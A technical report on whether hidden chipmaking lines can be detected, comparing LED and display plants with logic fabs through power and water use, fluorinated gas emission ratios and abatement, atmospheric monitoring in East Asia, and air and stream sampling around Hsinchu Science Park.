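Most of the arsenic should leave in solid waste. Plessey's exhaust would pass through columns of absorbent, and the supplier would take back about 20 columns a year. At most 0.3 kilograms of arsine would escape annually, based on the company's forecast stack concentration and air flow. Plessey would also send out about 100 cubic metres of arsenide waste water and 800 scrap wafers a year. Gallium is valuable enough to recover, and San'an reclaimed 9.4 tonnes of it in 2025.

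Polishing abrasive in waste water would be much weaker evidence for a logic fab if the site could be an LED plant, because LED plants also use it. Scholand and Dillon's inventory lists 2.3 litres of slurry per wafer, and San'an's Xiamen site recovered 116,500 tonnes of grinding waste water in 2025. Copper and cobalt would still be unusual at an LED plant, since the contacts in that inventory are made of silver, titanium, tungsten, aluminium, nickel, gold and tin.

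### Is an LED plant large enough to be a host?

One of the largest LED plants is in Kulim, Malaysia. The German company Osram opened it in 2017 after investing €1 billion, and claimed that it would be the world's largest plant for LED chips on six-inch wafers once complete (LEDinside, *Osram Inaugurates New Kulim 6-inch LED Chip Fab*, 2026). When it opened, the plan for the first phase was 20,000 wafers a week on a site of 100,000 square metres (LEDinside, *A Closer Look at Osram Kulim Plant*, 2026).

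That is slightly more wafer area than TSMC's first Arizona fab would process. The table's estimates of Kulim's use are Scholand and Dillon's figures scaled by area, as if every wafer carried gallium nitride.

| Plant | Wafer area per month | Average electrical load | Process water (million gallons a day) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LED plant with 50 reactors | 430 m² | 5 MW | 0.2 |
| Kulim, first phase as planned | 1,500 m² | 20 MW | 0.7 |
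| TSMC first fab | 1,400 m² | 119 MW | 3.6 |

The LED loads are uncertain. They come from individual process steps, so they probably omit much of the power for chillers and clean-room fans. But newer reactors may use far less energy. Plessey Semiconductors expects about 60 kilowatt-hours per run, compared with roughly 790 for a 24-wafer run at Scholand and Dillon's rate, although the crystals differ.

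San'an reported total energy use in 2025 equivalent to 227,380 tonnes of coal. Even if all of that was electricity, the average load across the whole company would be about 210 megawatts by China's standard conversion, less than twice the load of TSMC's first fab. San'an's Quanzhou site treats about 1.3 million gallons of waste water a day, a third of what that fab would send to the sewer.

Floor space would be less of an obstacle than power. A large logic fab's clean room can cover tens of thousands of square metres, and an LED plant the size of Kulim could spare enough space for a small line. But at TSMC's rate, even 1,000 wafer starts per month would draw about 6 megawatts, more than the estimate for the 50-reactor plant. Only the largest LED sites could supply that much without new power equipment. The line would also need its own 300-millimetre machines, since LED tools are built for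 smaller wafers.

An unused LED plant might have more capacity to spare. In 2024 ams Osram abandoned a newly completed microLED plant at Kulim after a customer, believed to be Apple, cancelled its order. Singh (2024), in *After losing major customer, Osram scales back micro LED dream*, reported that the building was for sale. A hidden line there could use the idle power and cooling, but any large electricity bill or gas delivery would stand out because there would be no LED production to explain it.

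## Fluorinated gases: what the emission inventories show for each product

National greenhouse gas inventories include estimates of the fluorinated gas that each kind of electronics plant releases, because most of these gases trap thousands of times more heat than the same weight of carbon dioxide. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a United Nations body, publishes the standard method for these estimates. *Electronics Industry Emissions* (Beu, Raoux and colleagues, 2019) gives the current emission factors for semiconductors, displays, solar cells and microelectromechanical systems (MEMS), the tiny moving parts in devices such as motion sensors. LED plants have no separate factors.

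The emission factors show that the mix of gases in a plant's exhaust differs between products, but the cleaning method, the abatement and the age of the plant can change it just as much. A verifier therefore may not be able to recognise a chip fab from the mix alone.

### What each gas does in a tool

In an etching or cleaning tool, an electrical discharge breaks a fluorinated gas into fluorine atoms and other fragments. The fluorine reacts with silicon to form silicon tetrafluoride, a gas that the pumps remove.

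NF3 is used mainly for cleaning, because it breaks up easily and leaves no carbon or sulphur behind. SF6 supplies a lot of fluorine and etches silicon and silicon nitride quickly, but on its own it etches sideways as well as down. Sideways etching matters little for a display transistor several micrometres wide, but it would ruin the much finer features of a processor.

The other main gases contain carbon. CF4 is a general etching gas for silicon, its oxide and its nitride. C2F6 also etches oxide, and chipmakers long used it to clean deposition chambers. CHF3 and heavier gases such as C4F6 and c-C4F8 have less fluorine per carbon atom. Their fragments leave a thin polymer on the sides of a hole. The polymer protects the sides while ions from above clear the bottom, so the hole stays narrow as it gets deeper.

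Some of each gas passes through the chamber without breaking up. The default unreacted share for etching 300-millimetre wafers is 65% for CF4, 38% for CHF3, 18% for c-C4F8 and 16% for NF3. Fragments also recombine into new gases, so a plant can emit gases it never bought. For example, etching with 100 kilograms of CHF3 produces about 7.6 kilograms of CF4 and 6.2 kilograms of C2F6.

NF3 contains no carbon, but it still forms CF4 when it reacts with a film that contains carbon. Advanced chips have carbon-containing films in the insulation between their copper wires. Display makers mostly deposit silicon and silicon nitride, and Beu and colleagues list no CF4 by-product for NF3 or SF6 in display tools.

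### Emissions per square metre

The IPCC's simplest method multiplies a plant's output area by a fixed factor for each gas. For displays, the area includes only the glass that carries transistors. For solar cells, the method also multiplies by the share of production that uses fluorinated gases. The table gives the factors in grams per square metre, with a dash where the IPCC provides none.

| Gas | Semiconductors | Displays | Solar cells | MEMS |
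|---|---|---|---|---|
| CF4 | 360 | 0.65 | 5 | 15 |
| C2F6 | 120 | – | 0.2 | – |
| C3F8 | 30 | – | – | – |
| CHF3 | 50 | 0.0024 | – | – |
| c-C4F8 | 10 | 0.001 | – | 76 |
| Other carbon-based etch gases | 7 | – | – | – |
| NF3 | 150 | 1.29 | – | – |
| SF6 | 50 | 4.14 | – | 1,860 |
| Nitrous oxide (N2O) | 1,010 | 17.06 | – | – |

CF4 emissions per square metre are about 550 times as high for chip wafers as for display glass, but SF6 emissions are only 12 times as high. The ratio of SF6 to CF4 is 0.14 for semiconductors, 6.4 for displays and 124 for MEMS. The ratio of C2F6 to NF3 is 0.8 for semiconductors and zero for displays.

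Chip fabs emit so many carbon-based gases because they have to cut fine holes and trenches through many different films. According to an early IPCC background paper, a complex chip may need up to 100 steps that use fluorinated gases. A display plant etches a few thin films in wide patterns, for which SF6 and a little CF4 are usually enough. Some display plants have also cleaned their chambers with SF6, a process in which 90% of the gas leaves unreacted. Older solar lines used CF4 to strip the doped layer from the edges of each cell, but many newer lines use liquid acid instead.

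SF6 dominates fluorinated gas emissions from MEMS plants because some of these plants etch holes through the wafer. The usual method alternates SF6, which etches the silicon, with c-C4F8, which coats the walls of the hole. Makers of AI chips use a similar process for the vertical connections in stacked memory and in the silicon base that joins memory to a processor. A site that does this packaging and also makes processors could therefore emit more SF6 than the semiconductor emission factors imply.

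Chip fabs, display plants and some thin-film solar plants all clean chambers with NF3, and regional estimates combine their emissions, so NF3 alone does not show what a plant makes. N2O is also poor evidence of the product, because chip and display makers both use it as an oxygen source when they deposit silicon oxide, and farmland and sewage works emit it too.

Fluorinated liquids might be more useful to someone with access to delivery records. They cool etching tools and chip testers, and slowly evaporate. The emission factors for manufacturing add up to 170 grams per square metre of wafer and 0.1 grams per square metre of display glass. A logic fab with 20,000 wafer starts per month would lose about 3 tonnes a year, twice as much as a Gen 10.5 plant processing 40,000 square metres of glass a day. Once the equipment is full, purchases should roughly match losses, so a small unexplained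 increase might be visible. But some data centres buy similar liquids for cooling, and a logic line could use other coolants in many of its tools.

### One tonne of NF3 from purchase to stack

Inventory compilers get a better estimate by starting with the gas a plant uses. They take the stock at the start of the year, add purchases, then subtract the stock at the end and anything returned to the supplier. Emissions of the original gas are then

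*E* = *C* × (1 − *U*) × (1 − *a* × *d* × *t*),

where *C* is the amount used and *U* is the share that breaks up in the tool. The last bracket covers abatement. In it, *a* is the share of the exhaust gas that comes from tools with abatement, *d* is the share that working equipment destroys and *t* is the fraction of the time that it works.

Suppose a 300-millimetre fab buys 1,000 kilograms of NF3. The default assumption is that a tenth stays in the containers and goes back to the supplier, so 900 kilograms enter the tools. The example also assumes that every tool has abatement that works 98% of the time, with default destruction rates of 95% for NF3 and 89% for CF4.

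| Amount (kilograms) | Remote plasma cleaning | Plasma inside the chamber |
|---|---|---|
| NF3 entering the tools | 900 | 900 |
| NF3 leaving the tools unreacted | 16 | 180 |
| NF3 leaving the stack | 1.1 | 12 |
| CF4 formed in the tools | 34 | 33 |
| CF4 leaving the stack | 4.4 | 4.3 |

Remote plasma cleaning breaks up NF3 in a separate unit before it reaches the chamber. This leaves 1.8% of the NF3 intact, compared with 20% when the plasma is generated inside the chamber. With remote cleaning, the stack releases four times as much CF4 as NF3, even though the plant buys no CF4 for this process.

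A plant that used less than 6 kilograms of NF3 in older tools without abatement could emit the same 1.1 kilograms. If the abatement equipment covered only 80% of the exhaust gas, NF3 emissions from remote cleaning would rise from 1.1 to 4.1 kilograms.

Burners can add more CF4, because remote cleaning turns much of the NF3 into fluorine gas, which can react with the burner's natural gas or other hydrocarbon fuel. Unless the manufacturer certifies that this does not happen, Beu and colleagues assume that 9.3% of the NF3 by weight becomes CF4. Their formula applies that share only to unreacted NF3, which adds 1.5 kilograms of CF4 in this example. That is probably too little, because the fluorine comes from NF3 that has already broken up. Applying 9.3% to all of the broken-up NF3 would give 82 kilograms, far more CF4 than all the other sources in the table.

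### How abatement changes the ratios

CF4 is especially hard for abatement systems to destroy. By default, 11% of it is assumed to get through, compared with 5% of NF3, 4% of SF6, and 2% of C2F6 and CHF3. If a chip fab treated all its exhaust, its ratio of SF6 to CF4 would fall from 0.14 to 0.05, and its ratio of C2F6 to NF3 from 0.8 to 0.3. If a display plant did the same, its ratio of SF6 to CF4 would fall from 6.4 to 2.3, still far above the chip fab's.

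Treating only some of the exhaust could remove that difference. A display plant that treated its SF6 but not its CF4 would have a ratio of 0.25, and a chip fab that did the opposite would have a ratio of 1.3. An observer relying on the default factors could then mistake each plant for the other. This is plausible because operators often install abatement on chamber-cleaning and etching tools at different times.

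CF4 from burners could have an even larger effect at a display plant. If all the plant's NF3 emissions came from remote cleaning, and 3% of the gas passed through unreacted (the default share), the plant would use about 43 grams of NF3 per square metre of glass. If burners converted 9.3% of the broken-up gas to CF4, they would produce nearly 4 grams of CF4 per square metre, six times the display factor. If the plant also abated its SF6, the ratio of SF6 to CF4 could fall to about 0.04, below the default for a chip fab.

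CHF3 and the heavier fluorocarbons are harder to account for at a display plant, because burning NF3 does not normally produce them. Abatement removes about 98% of them, so their absence from a stack sample would be little evidence that a plant does not use them. Regular purchases of several of these gases by a display or solar plant would be good evidence of fine etching. Memory fabs and some other chip plants also buy them.

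### What the factors leave out

Beu and colleagues say that compilers should use the area factors only for national inventories. They expect the estimated total to be very uncertain and call the split among individual gases uncertain too. A test based on the ratio of two gases depends entirely on that split.

The semiconductor factors also average very different fabs, combining logic with memory and old processes with new ones. The World Semiconductor Council, an industry body, calculated them from seven years of gas purchases, and the unreacted shares assume an equal split between 200- and 300-millimetre wafers.

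A lot of C2F6 would be better evidence of an older chip fab than of an advanced logic line. The detailed emission factors for wafers of 200 millimetres or less include chamber cleaning with C2F6, which leaves 55% of the gas unreacted. The factors for 300-millimetre wafers list NF3 for cleaning and C2F6 only for etching. A modern line would still form a little C2F6 as a by-product.

The IPCC display factors may also be out of date. At the production rates assumed earlier for Foxconn's planned Gen 10.5 plant in Wisconsin, they give five to seven times as much NF3 as the air permit implied and roughly 20 to 25 times as much SF6, even though the permit figures were meant to be upper limits. Foxconn also expected slightly less SF6 than NF3, while the IPCC factors give three times as much SF6 as NF3. The most likely explanation is that the company planned to clean its chambers with remote NF3 plasma,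 but the permit records do not show whether it did.

The IPCC kept its 2006 emission factors for solar cells. At 5 grams of CF4 per square metre, a plant making 10 gigawatts of cells a year would emit about 200 tonnes, nearly as much as the whole US chip industry reports. A modern plant that etches with liquids might emit none. CF4 at a solar plant could come from an old dry-etching process, so a verifier would have to check the equipment before treating the gas as a sign of chipmaking.

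### What US plants report

Larger electronics plants in the United States report their emissions to the EPA. The agency's *GHGRP Electronics Manufacturing* gives total emissions equivalent to 5.5 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from 46 facilities in 2023. It puts chip, LED, display, solar and MEMS plants in one category and combines CF4, C2F6 and similar gases in one row, so the summary does not show what any plant makes.

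*Industrial Processes and Product Use*, a chapter of the EPA's draft national inventory for 1990 to 2023, lists the gases separately for semiconductor makers. The reported amounts for 2023 include 238.7 tonnes of CF4, 72.4 of C2F6, 33.6 of NF3, 31.5 of SF6 and 23.7 of CHF3. The next table compares the ratios with the IPCC's semiconductor factors.

| Ratio by weight | IPCC factors | US 1990 | US 2005 | US 2023 |
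|---|---|---|---|---|
| SF6 to CF4 | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| CHF3 to CF4 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| C2F6 to NF3 | 0.8 | 57 | 6.2 | 2.2 |

At the semiconductor plants, the ratio of SF6 to CF4 stayed well below the display value of 6.4, while the ratio of C2F6 to NF3 fell by a factor of more than 25 as chipmakers changed how they cleaned their chambers. The C2F6-to-NF3 ratio is therefore a much better guide to the age of the equipment than to the product.

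These figures are not fully independent of the IPCC's. Plants normally calculate their emissions from gas use instead of measuring them at the stack, and the default factors in eCFR's *Table I-4 to Subpart I of Part 98*, part of the US reporting rules, are almost the same as the IPCC's. Both sets put the unreacted share at 65% for CF4 and 80% for C2F6 in etching on 300-millimetre wafers. The comparison therefore mainly tests whether the assumed mix of gases is realistic. The 1990 figures are even weaker evidence because the EPA modelled them.

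For plants that did not report, the EPA long estimated emissions from the area of silicon multiplied by the number of layers, a measure similar to TSMC's. Including layers accounts for differences between chips that a factor based only on wafer area misses. In the EPA's example, a processor with 65-nanometre features might need 11 layers of wiring, compared with 8 for a 130-nanometre device. Memory chips need about half as many wiring layers as processors with features of the same size.

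Only two solar makers reported emissions, in 2011, 2012, 2015 and 2016, and none has since. One had 28% of US capacity in 2016, and its emissions were consistent with etching with CF4 alone. The other had less than 4% and cleaned its chambers with NF3 in a remote plasma. US rules had no emission factor for that process in solar plants, so the company had to report all the NF3 it used as emitted. If its tools broke down NF3 as well as those in chip fabs, this would have overstated its emissions of the gas before abatement about fiftyfold.

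Plants that make more than one type of product are also a problem, because each fab must choose a single category. The EPA believes that some plants making both chips and MEMS report only as chipmakers. A display company with a small logic line could likewise report everything under displays without the national totals looking unusual.

A small fab might not have to report, because the threshold is the equivalent of 25,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year before abatement. One version of the calculation in the eCFR uses the plant's full capacity, even if it runs below that level. With the IPCC's semiconductor factors, a fab would reach the threshold at about 3,500 wafer starts per month. Large fabs are far above it, and Environmental Chemistry Group's *Semiconductor Manufacturing* cites EPA data showing that a modern one can exceed 500,000 tonnes.

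### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

A fixed emission factor can quickly become outdated. Semenova (2025), in *Semiconductor Emission Explorer*, compiled company reports from 28 chipmakers and found that their direct emissions fell by 30% between 2021 and 2023, from 27.2 to 18.9 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, while worldwide wafer capacity rose by about 10%. She thinks that better abatement and idle capacity during an industry downturn both contributed. Three memory makers accounted for 47% of the 2023 total, which is another reason not to treat a semiconductor average as a profile of logic fabs.

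Shi, Wang and Xia, in *Environmental Science & Technology*, measured how well abatement equipment destroyed the main process gases and applied the results to Shanghai's chip industry in 2022. Their emissions estimates were 7.4 to 23 times as high as those based on the IPCC's 2019 default destruction rates. For a gas with a default rate of 98%, such an increase would mean that 15 to 46% of the gas escaped instead of 2%.

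Poor abatement cannot raise emissions of every gas by the same factor. Under the default, 11% of CF4 already passes through the equipment, so emissions of unreacted CF4 could rise at most about ninefold even if none of it were destroyed. Poor abatement would therefore change the ratios between gases as well as the total, and a verifier would need the plant's destruction rate for each gas.

In contrast to the Shanghai comparison, Jeong and Lee (2026), in *Comparative Analysis of F-GHGs Emission Estimates*, tested Korean chip plants with advanced abatement and concluded that the IPCC's 2006 factors, which South Korea still uses, overestimate emissions. The two results are compatible because the Shanghai comparison used the 2019 destruction rates, while the Korean study criticized the 2006 factors. Given both results, it is risky to apply one country's factors to a suspicious plant in another.

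A verifier with access could measure the exhaust directly. A test under the IPCC's stack method lasts at least eight hours, and the instruments must be able to detect 20 parts per billion of most of the main gases and 4 parts per billion of SF6. Testers then divide the emissions by the plant's gas use during the test to get an emission factor for that site. Beu and colleagues did not consider continuous monitoring economical in 2019. However, *Real-Time Monitoring and Quantification of Fluorinated Greenhouse Gases in Semiconductor/Display Manufacturing* (Jeong, 2026) proposes a simple method for CF4 and NF3 that uses a residual gas analyser, which sorts molecules by mass.

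Measurements taken before the abatement equipment would reveal more about the process than those at the stack, but inspectors would have to know about every exhaust line. Gas accounts would be a useful but not very precise check. When a plant uses a model to divide its gas among etching, cleaning and other processes, the IPCC accepts an error of up to 20% for the gas the plant uses most. If a logic line took a few per cent of a display plant's NF3, that amount could fall within the margin, but the plant would still have to explain the line's CHF3 and C4F6.

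## Air and river sampling outside the fence: East Asian stations and Hsinchu Science Park

Some of what escapes a plant's treatment equipment reaches air and water that anyone can sample. Scientists have looked for it at monitoring stations hundreds of kilometres downwind, and at streets, rooftops, wells and streams near working plants in Taiwan. They can use measurements from the distant stations to estimate a large country's emissions, but not to locate a single factory. With samples taken nearby, they can sometimes identify the type of plant, unless it shares its drains or its air with many others.

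### From a reading to an emission estimate

The most sensitive air measurements come from the Advanced Global Atmospheric Gases Experiment (AGAGE), a network of mostly remote stations. Their instruments freeze the trace gases out of an air sample, separate them and identify each one by mass. *Nitrogen trifluoride in the global atmosphere* (Weiss, Mühle and colleagues, 2008) reported the first background measurements of NF3. The concentration had risen from about 0.02 parts per trillion in 1978 to 0.454 in July 2008.

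For East Asia, the key station is Gosan, on the South Korean island of Jeju. Wind from the open ocean brings background air, while wind from China, Korea or Japan carries whatever the factories there have released. A transport model uses weather records to trace the air backwards. For each square on a map, it calculates how much a tonne of gas released there would have raised the reading. If *y* is a reading, *b* is the background, *x* is the emissions from a square and *h* is the sensitivity of the reading to that square, then

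*y* = *b* + *h*₁*x*₁ + *h*₂*x*₂ + … + error.

Thousands of readings in different winds give thousands of these equations, but they still don't determine every *x*, because air that has crossed an industrial region carries mixed emissions from many sources. Modellers therefore start with a prior estimate, often based on an inventory, and adjust it until it fits the readings, as *Substantial increase in perfluorocarbons CF4 (PFC-14) and C2F6 (PFC-116) emissions in China* describes for nine Chinese stations. A square that is rarely upwind has a sensitivity near zero and stays close to its prior value, so some of the fine detail on an emissions map may come from the prior estimate.

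The squares are also large. *Emissions of HFC-23 do not reflect commitments made under the Kigali Amendment* applied the method at Gosan to HFC-23, which chipmakers call CHF3, and used squares from 0.5 to 12 degrees on a side. Near South Korea, a half-degree square measures about 55 by 45 kilometres. About 400 areas the size of Taiwan's Hsinchu Science Park, which covers about 6 square kilometres, would fit inside it.

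### NF3 emissions in East Asia

*Increases in Global and East Asian Nitrogen Trifluoride (NF3) Emissions* (Liu, Sheng and colleagues, 2024) estimates emissions from 2015 to 2021 using readings from eight AGAGE stations. The table gives the estimates in tonnes a year, with one standard deviation.

| Region | 2015 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| World | 1,930 ± 580 | 3,380 ± 610 |
| China, including Taiwan | 930 ± 150 | 1,530 ± 200 |
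| South Korea | 380 ± 70 | 650 ± 100 |

East Asia accounted for about 73% of the global increase: 41% from China and Taiwan, 19% from South Korea and 13% from Japan. Of the three countries, only Japan reports its NF3 emissions to the United Nations each year, and Liu and colleagues' estimates for Japan were higher than the reported figures.

The total for China looks fairly reliable. Weng, An and colleagues (2024), in *Nitrogen Trifluoride Emissions in China from 2017 to 2021*, used nine stations inside China and a different model, and estimated the 2021 total at 1,410 tonnes (range 1,280 to 1,550). Estimates for smaller countries agree less well. For South Korea in 2015, *Inverse modelling of CF4 and NF3 emissions in East Asia* (2018) gives 600 ± 70 tonnes, more than 1.5 times Liu and colleagues' figure. Japan's emissions are even harder to estimate, partly because Gosan is usually upwind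 of Japan. *Revealing the global emission gaps for fully fluorinated greenhouse gases* lists station-based estimates for Japan of 750 ± 332 tonnes in 2014 and 110 ± 390 tonnes in 2015, a range that includes zero.

A single fab releases far less NF3. With the IPCC's default factor for semiconductors, a fab with 20,000 wafer starts per month would release about 2.5 tonnes a year without abatement. Eighty such fabs would together release no more than one standard deviation of the 2021 estimate for China. Even if real emissions were 23 times as high, the largest gap Shi and colleagues found in Shanghai, the fab would release only 58 tonnes a year.

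The main obstacle is tracing NF3 to a particular fab, rather than detecting it. Suppose that 300 kilometres downwind the fab's exhaust had spread into a plume 50 kilometres wide and 1 kilometre deep, in a wind of 5 metres a second. It would raise the NF3 reading by about 0.1 parts per trillion, which a good instrument might detect. But the same wind would carry NF3 from every other plant along its path, and it would be impossible to tell from the reading which plant had contributed the 0.1.

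Better maps would not fully solve the problem, because not all NF3 emissions come from the plants that use the gas. Weng and colleagues found large emissions in the Pearl and Yangtze river deltas and in Hubei, which have many chip plants, and also in the northern provinces of Hebei, Henan and Shandong. The northern emissions might come partly from factories that make NF3. According to Mysteel's *China nitrogen trifluoride capacity rises 32% YoY by Nov* (2025), China could make 47,000 tonnes of NF3 a year by November 2025, and one of the major new projects belongs to a company in Handan, Hebei. If producers running at that capacity lost 1% of their output, they would release 470 tonnes a year, a third of Weng and colleagues' total for 2021.

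Something similar seems to have happened with SF6 in Germany. Inventory compilers had attributed much of the country's emissions to old soundproof windows filled with the gas. *Characterization of German SF6 emissions* instead traced about a third of the total to one region that has SF6 production and recycling. German emissions were 89 ± 15 tonnes in 2023, so the region released roughly 30 tonnes. That is a small source for distant stations to detect, but it is still about 35 times the 0.85 tonnes of SF6 that the example fab would release.

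The best-known use of the method to check a treaty concerned CFC-11, an ozone-depleting gas that countries had agreed to stop producing. *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* found that emissions there were 7,000 ± 3,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, mainly around Shandong and Hebei. Choi, Western and colleagues (2026) used readings from Gosan to estimate East Asian emissions of halon-2402, whose production has been banned since 2010. Both cases were easier than finding a hidden fab, because a large rise in emissions of a banned gas is suspicious in itself, whereas thousands of tonnes of NF3 emissions are legal. The CFC-11 increase was also nearly 3,000 times the example fab's NF3 emissions.

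### Separating smelters from chip plants

The stations cannot locate a single factory, but they have helped to identify an industry by its mix of gases. Aluminium smelters and chip plants are the two main sources of CF4 and C2F6. Smelters release both gases when a cell runs short of alumina, the ore it reduces, and fluorine from the molten salt reacts with the carbon anode. In *Quantifying aluminum and semiconductor industry perfluorocarbon emissions from atmospheric measurements*, Kim, Fraser and colleagues (2014) tested whether the ratio of the two gases differed enough to tell the industries apart.

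Air samples from regions with only smelters or chip plants, or nearly so, show how much C2F6 each industry emits relative to CF4. Southern Australia had two smelters and no chip plants, and stations there picked up plumes with 0.10 ± 0.01 kilograms of C2F6 for each kilogram of CF4. Exhaust tests at another Australian smelter gave 0.11, which is good independent support for that ratio. South Korea, Japan and Taiwan had many chip plants and very little smelting. Plumes that reached Gosan from those countries had ratios of 0.35, 0.51 and 0.34, respectively, and the average, weighted by chipmaking capacity, was 0.40 ± 0.19.

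With the two ratios, a little algebra divides any total between the industries. If a region's overall ratio is *R*, the chip industry's share of its CF4 is

(*R* − 0.10) / (0.40 − 0.10).

A region that released 1,000 tonnes of CF4 and 190 tonnes of C2F6 would have a C2F6-to-CF4 ratio of 0.19, so chip plants would account for 30% of the CF4. That share depends heavily on the ratio for chip plants, which is uncertain. The share would be 82% with a chip ratio of 0.21, the bottom of Kim and colleagues' range, and 18% with a ratio of 0.59.

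Kim and colleagues applied the method to global emissions from 1990 to 2010 and found that chipmakers' reported CF4 emissions were too low by a factor of about 3.6, with a range of 1.4 to 25. The industry was probably under-reporting, but the range is too wide to establish by how much.

A verifier would have trouble using the same ratio to find a logic fab, because the three countries that supplied the chip ratio also made most of the world's display panels. Semiconductor Engineering's *More Than Just Carbon Dioxide* notes that display makers use these gases too, and that it is unclear whether Kim and colleagues knew that the chip industry's reports exclude display plants. The measured "semiconductor" ratio is therefore a ratio for East Asian electronics.

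Abatement could erase the difference between fabs and smelters, because the equipment destroys C2F6 better than CF4. The IPCC's default factors for semiconductors, which assume no abatement, give a C2F6-to-CF4 ratio of 0.33. That is close to the ratio measured at Gosan, and Kim and colleagues note that South Korean plants did not abate their emissions at the time. A fab that treated all its exhaust would have a ratio of about 0.06, lower than a smelter's.

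### How much gas reaches the fence

Concentrations are thousands of times higher close to a plant. Suppose a fab's exhaust has spread into a plume 200 metres wide and 100 metres deep one kilometre downwind, in a wind of 3 metres a second. Each second's emissions then mix into 60,000 cubic metres of air. The table shows how many parts per trillion a fab with 20,000 wafer starts per month would add to the air there, based on the IPCC's default factors.

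| Gas | Added without abatement | Added with all exhaust treated | Approximate global background |
|---|---|---|---|
| CF4 | 880 | 97 | 90 |
| NF3 | 450 | 22 | A few |
| C2F6 | 190 | 4 | 5 |
| CHF3 | 150 | 3 | 37 |
| SF6 | 74 | 3 | 12 |

The real values would vary several-fold with the weather and stack height. Still, a laboratory with an AGAGE-type instrument could probably measure all of these increases in a flask of air, especially if someone filled a second flask upwind at the same time to measure the background. The method would be cheap and would not require entering the plant.

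A small hidden line with 1,000 wafer starts per month would be much harder to detect, because it would add only a twentieth of the amounts in the table. If the line's exhaust were well treated, even its CHF3, which display plants barely release, would add only about 0.15 parts per trillion to a background of 37, too little to measure reliably.

Instruments that measure air on site are less sensitive. An open-path infrared spectrometer sends a beam through the outdoor air and measures which wavelengths the gases along it absorb. *Assessment Of The Environmental Air In A Semiconductor Industrial Area* (Lo, Chang and colleagues, 2000) describes one set up at a downwind fence, which identified ammonia, methanol, CF4 and SF6 at concentrations of parts per billion or slightly less. One part per billion is 1,000 parts per trillion, so an instrument with that sensitivity might detect CF4 from a fab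 with untreated exhaust but would miss nearly everything from a fab that treats its exhaust well.

Two spectrometers can also help locate the source of a gas. Sung, Shie and Lu (2014), in *Locating sources of hazardous gas emissions using dual pollution rose plots*, ran a pair on the roof of a chip plant for a week. For each gas, they took the highest 20% of readings at each instrument and noted the wind direction. Each set of directions pointed back towards a possible source, which was most likely where the two sets crossed. SF6, CF4, C2F6 and nitrogen dioxide came from the plant's own stacks, while methanol and ammonia came from outside the plant.

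Those results suggest that fluorinated gases are better than ammonia for linking emissions to a particular plant, because fewer neighbours release them. Someone who measured ammonia on that roof with one instrument and no wind data might have wrongly blamed the plant below. Sung and colleagues also had permission to be on the roof, which a verifier outside the fence would not have.

Short releases are also hard to detect. Chang, Lin and colleagues found that odours in the park lasted less than a minute and changed instrument readings by less than 1 part per million (*Characteristics of odor in Hsinchu Science Park*, 2012). A sampler that averages over several hours would dilute such a release several hundredfold. Tsao, Wu and colleagues used three spectrometers for three days to investigate smells among a chip plant and its neighbours (*Efficacy of using multiple open-path Fourier transform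 infrared (OP-FTIR) spectrometers*, 2011). A verifier might need as many spectrometers to catch brief releases from an unknown direction.

### Acids, ammonia and arsenic in the air around Hsinchu

The surroundings of Hsinchu Science Park have been studied more closely than those of any other electronics district. At the end of 2001 the park had 312 companies, of which 123 worked on integrated circuits and 51 on optoelectronics, which includes displays and LEDs. *Concentration Profiles of Acidic and Basic Air Pollutants Around an Industrial Park* (Tsai, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2003) reports 12-hour air samples taken once a month at 13 schools and residential buildings from August 2000 to October 2001.

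Hydrogen fluoride was the only pollutant whose average concentration tracked the monthly sales of the park's companies well. Total fluoride at some sites exceeded Taiwan's limit of 10 micrograms per cubic metre. Sulphate and nitric acid were spread fairly evenly and seemed to come from the wider region. The park's chipmakers used more sulphuric acid than any other acid, but it evaporates much less readily than hydrofluoric acid.

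The fluoride results suggest that a verifier could sample outdoor air to check whether a plant had shut down as agreed. They are much less useful for identifying what a plant makes, since chip, display and solar plants all use hydrofluoric acid. The link between fluoride and sales is also based on only 15 sampling days, and the weather varied greatly between them. Hydrogen fluoride levels on a calm day in August 2001 were 0.77 to 2.36 times those on a windy day in September, depending on the site. Checking one plant's output would require many more samples and a record of the wind.

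Ammonia averaged 14 parts per billion and was usually highest at three sites next to a chip plant. Those sites were also low-lying and often downwind of the rest of the park, so some of the ammonia could have come from other companies. Solvents are also hard to trace to a source. Lo and colleagues measured 7 to 10 parts per billion of acetone in the area they studied, but acetone comes from paint, glue and cleaning products as well as from factories.

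Arsenic has been hard to trace, though it should be more distinctive. Chein, Hsu and colleagues tested 20 stacks in the park in 2002 for *Evaluation of arsenical emission from semiconductor and opto-electronics facilities in Hsinchu, Taiwan* (2006). The highest emission rate was 0.14 grams an hour, or about 1.25 kilograms a year if constant. They also sampled outdoor airborne particles twice at 15 sites and found up to 120 nanograms of arsenic per cubic metre.

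The stacks they tested cannot easily explain that much arsenic. Under the assumptions in the table above, the worst stack would add about 0.7 nanograms per cubic metre one kilometre away. A much more detailed model in Hsieh's *Use CALPUFF Model to Simulate the Distribution of Airborne Arsenic* (2010) also predicted far less arsenic than Chein and colleagues had measured. Hsieh suspected that the emissions data were incomplete. Coal burning and metalworking, which commonly release arsenic, might also have contributed.

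A logic fab would be very hard to find by measuring arsenic in the air. If it used 7 kilograms of arsine a year and 1% escaped, it would add about 0.04 nanograms of arsenic per cubic metre one kilometre away. A particle filter might miss even that, because arsine is a gas.

### Metals in the Keya stream

Treated waste water from the Hsinchu park flows into the Keya, a small river that runs to a coastal wetland. *Multivariate analyses to evaluate the contamination, ecological risk, and source apportionment* gives the permitted discharge as 104,842 cubic metres a day. The same watershed has more than 500 factories, including electroplaters, paper mills, and cement and glass works, so copper, zinc or nickel in the lower Keya could come from many different factories.

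Tungsten, which chipmakers use for contacts and then polish, has fewer likely sources. Hsu, Hsieh and colleagues (2011) measured it in a stream that receives treated wastewater from a Taiwanese science park with many chipmakers. The treated water made up about half of the stream's flow and contained up to 400 micrograms of dissolved tungsten per litre, compared with an average of less than 0.1 in the world's rivers. Tungsten in the sediment reached 300 micrograms per gram.

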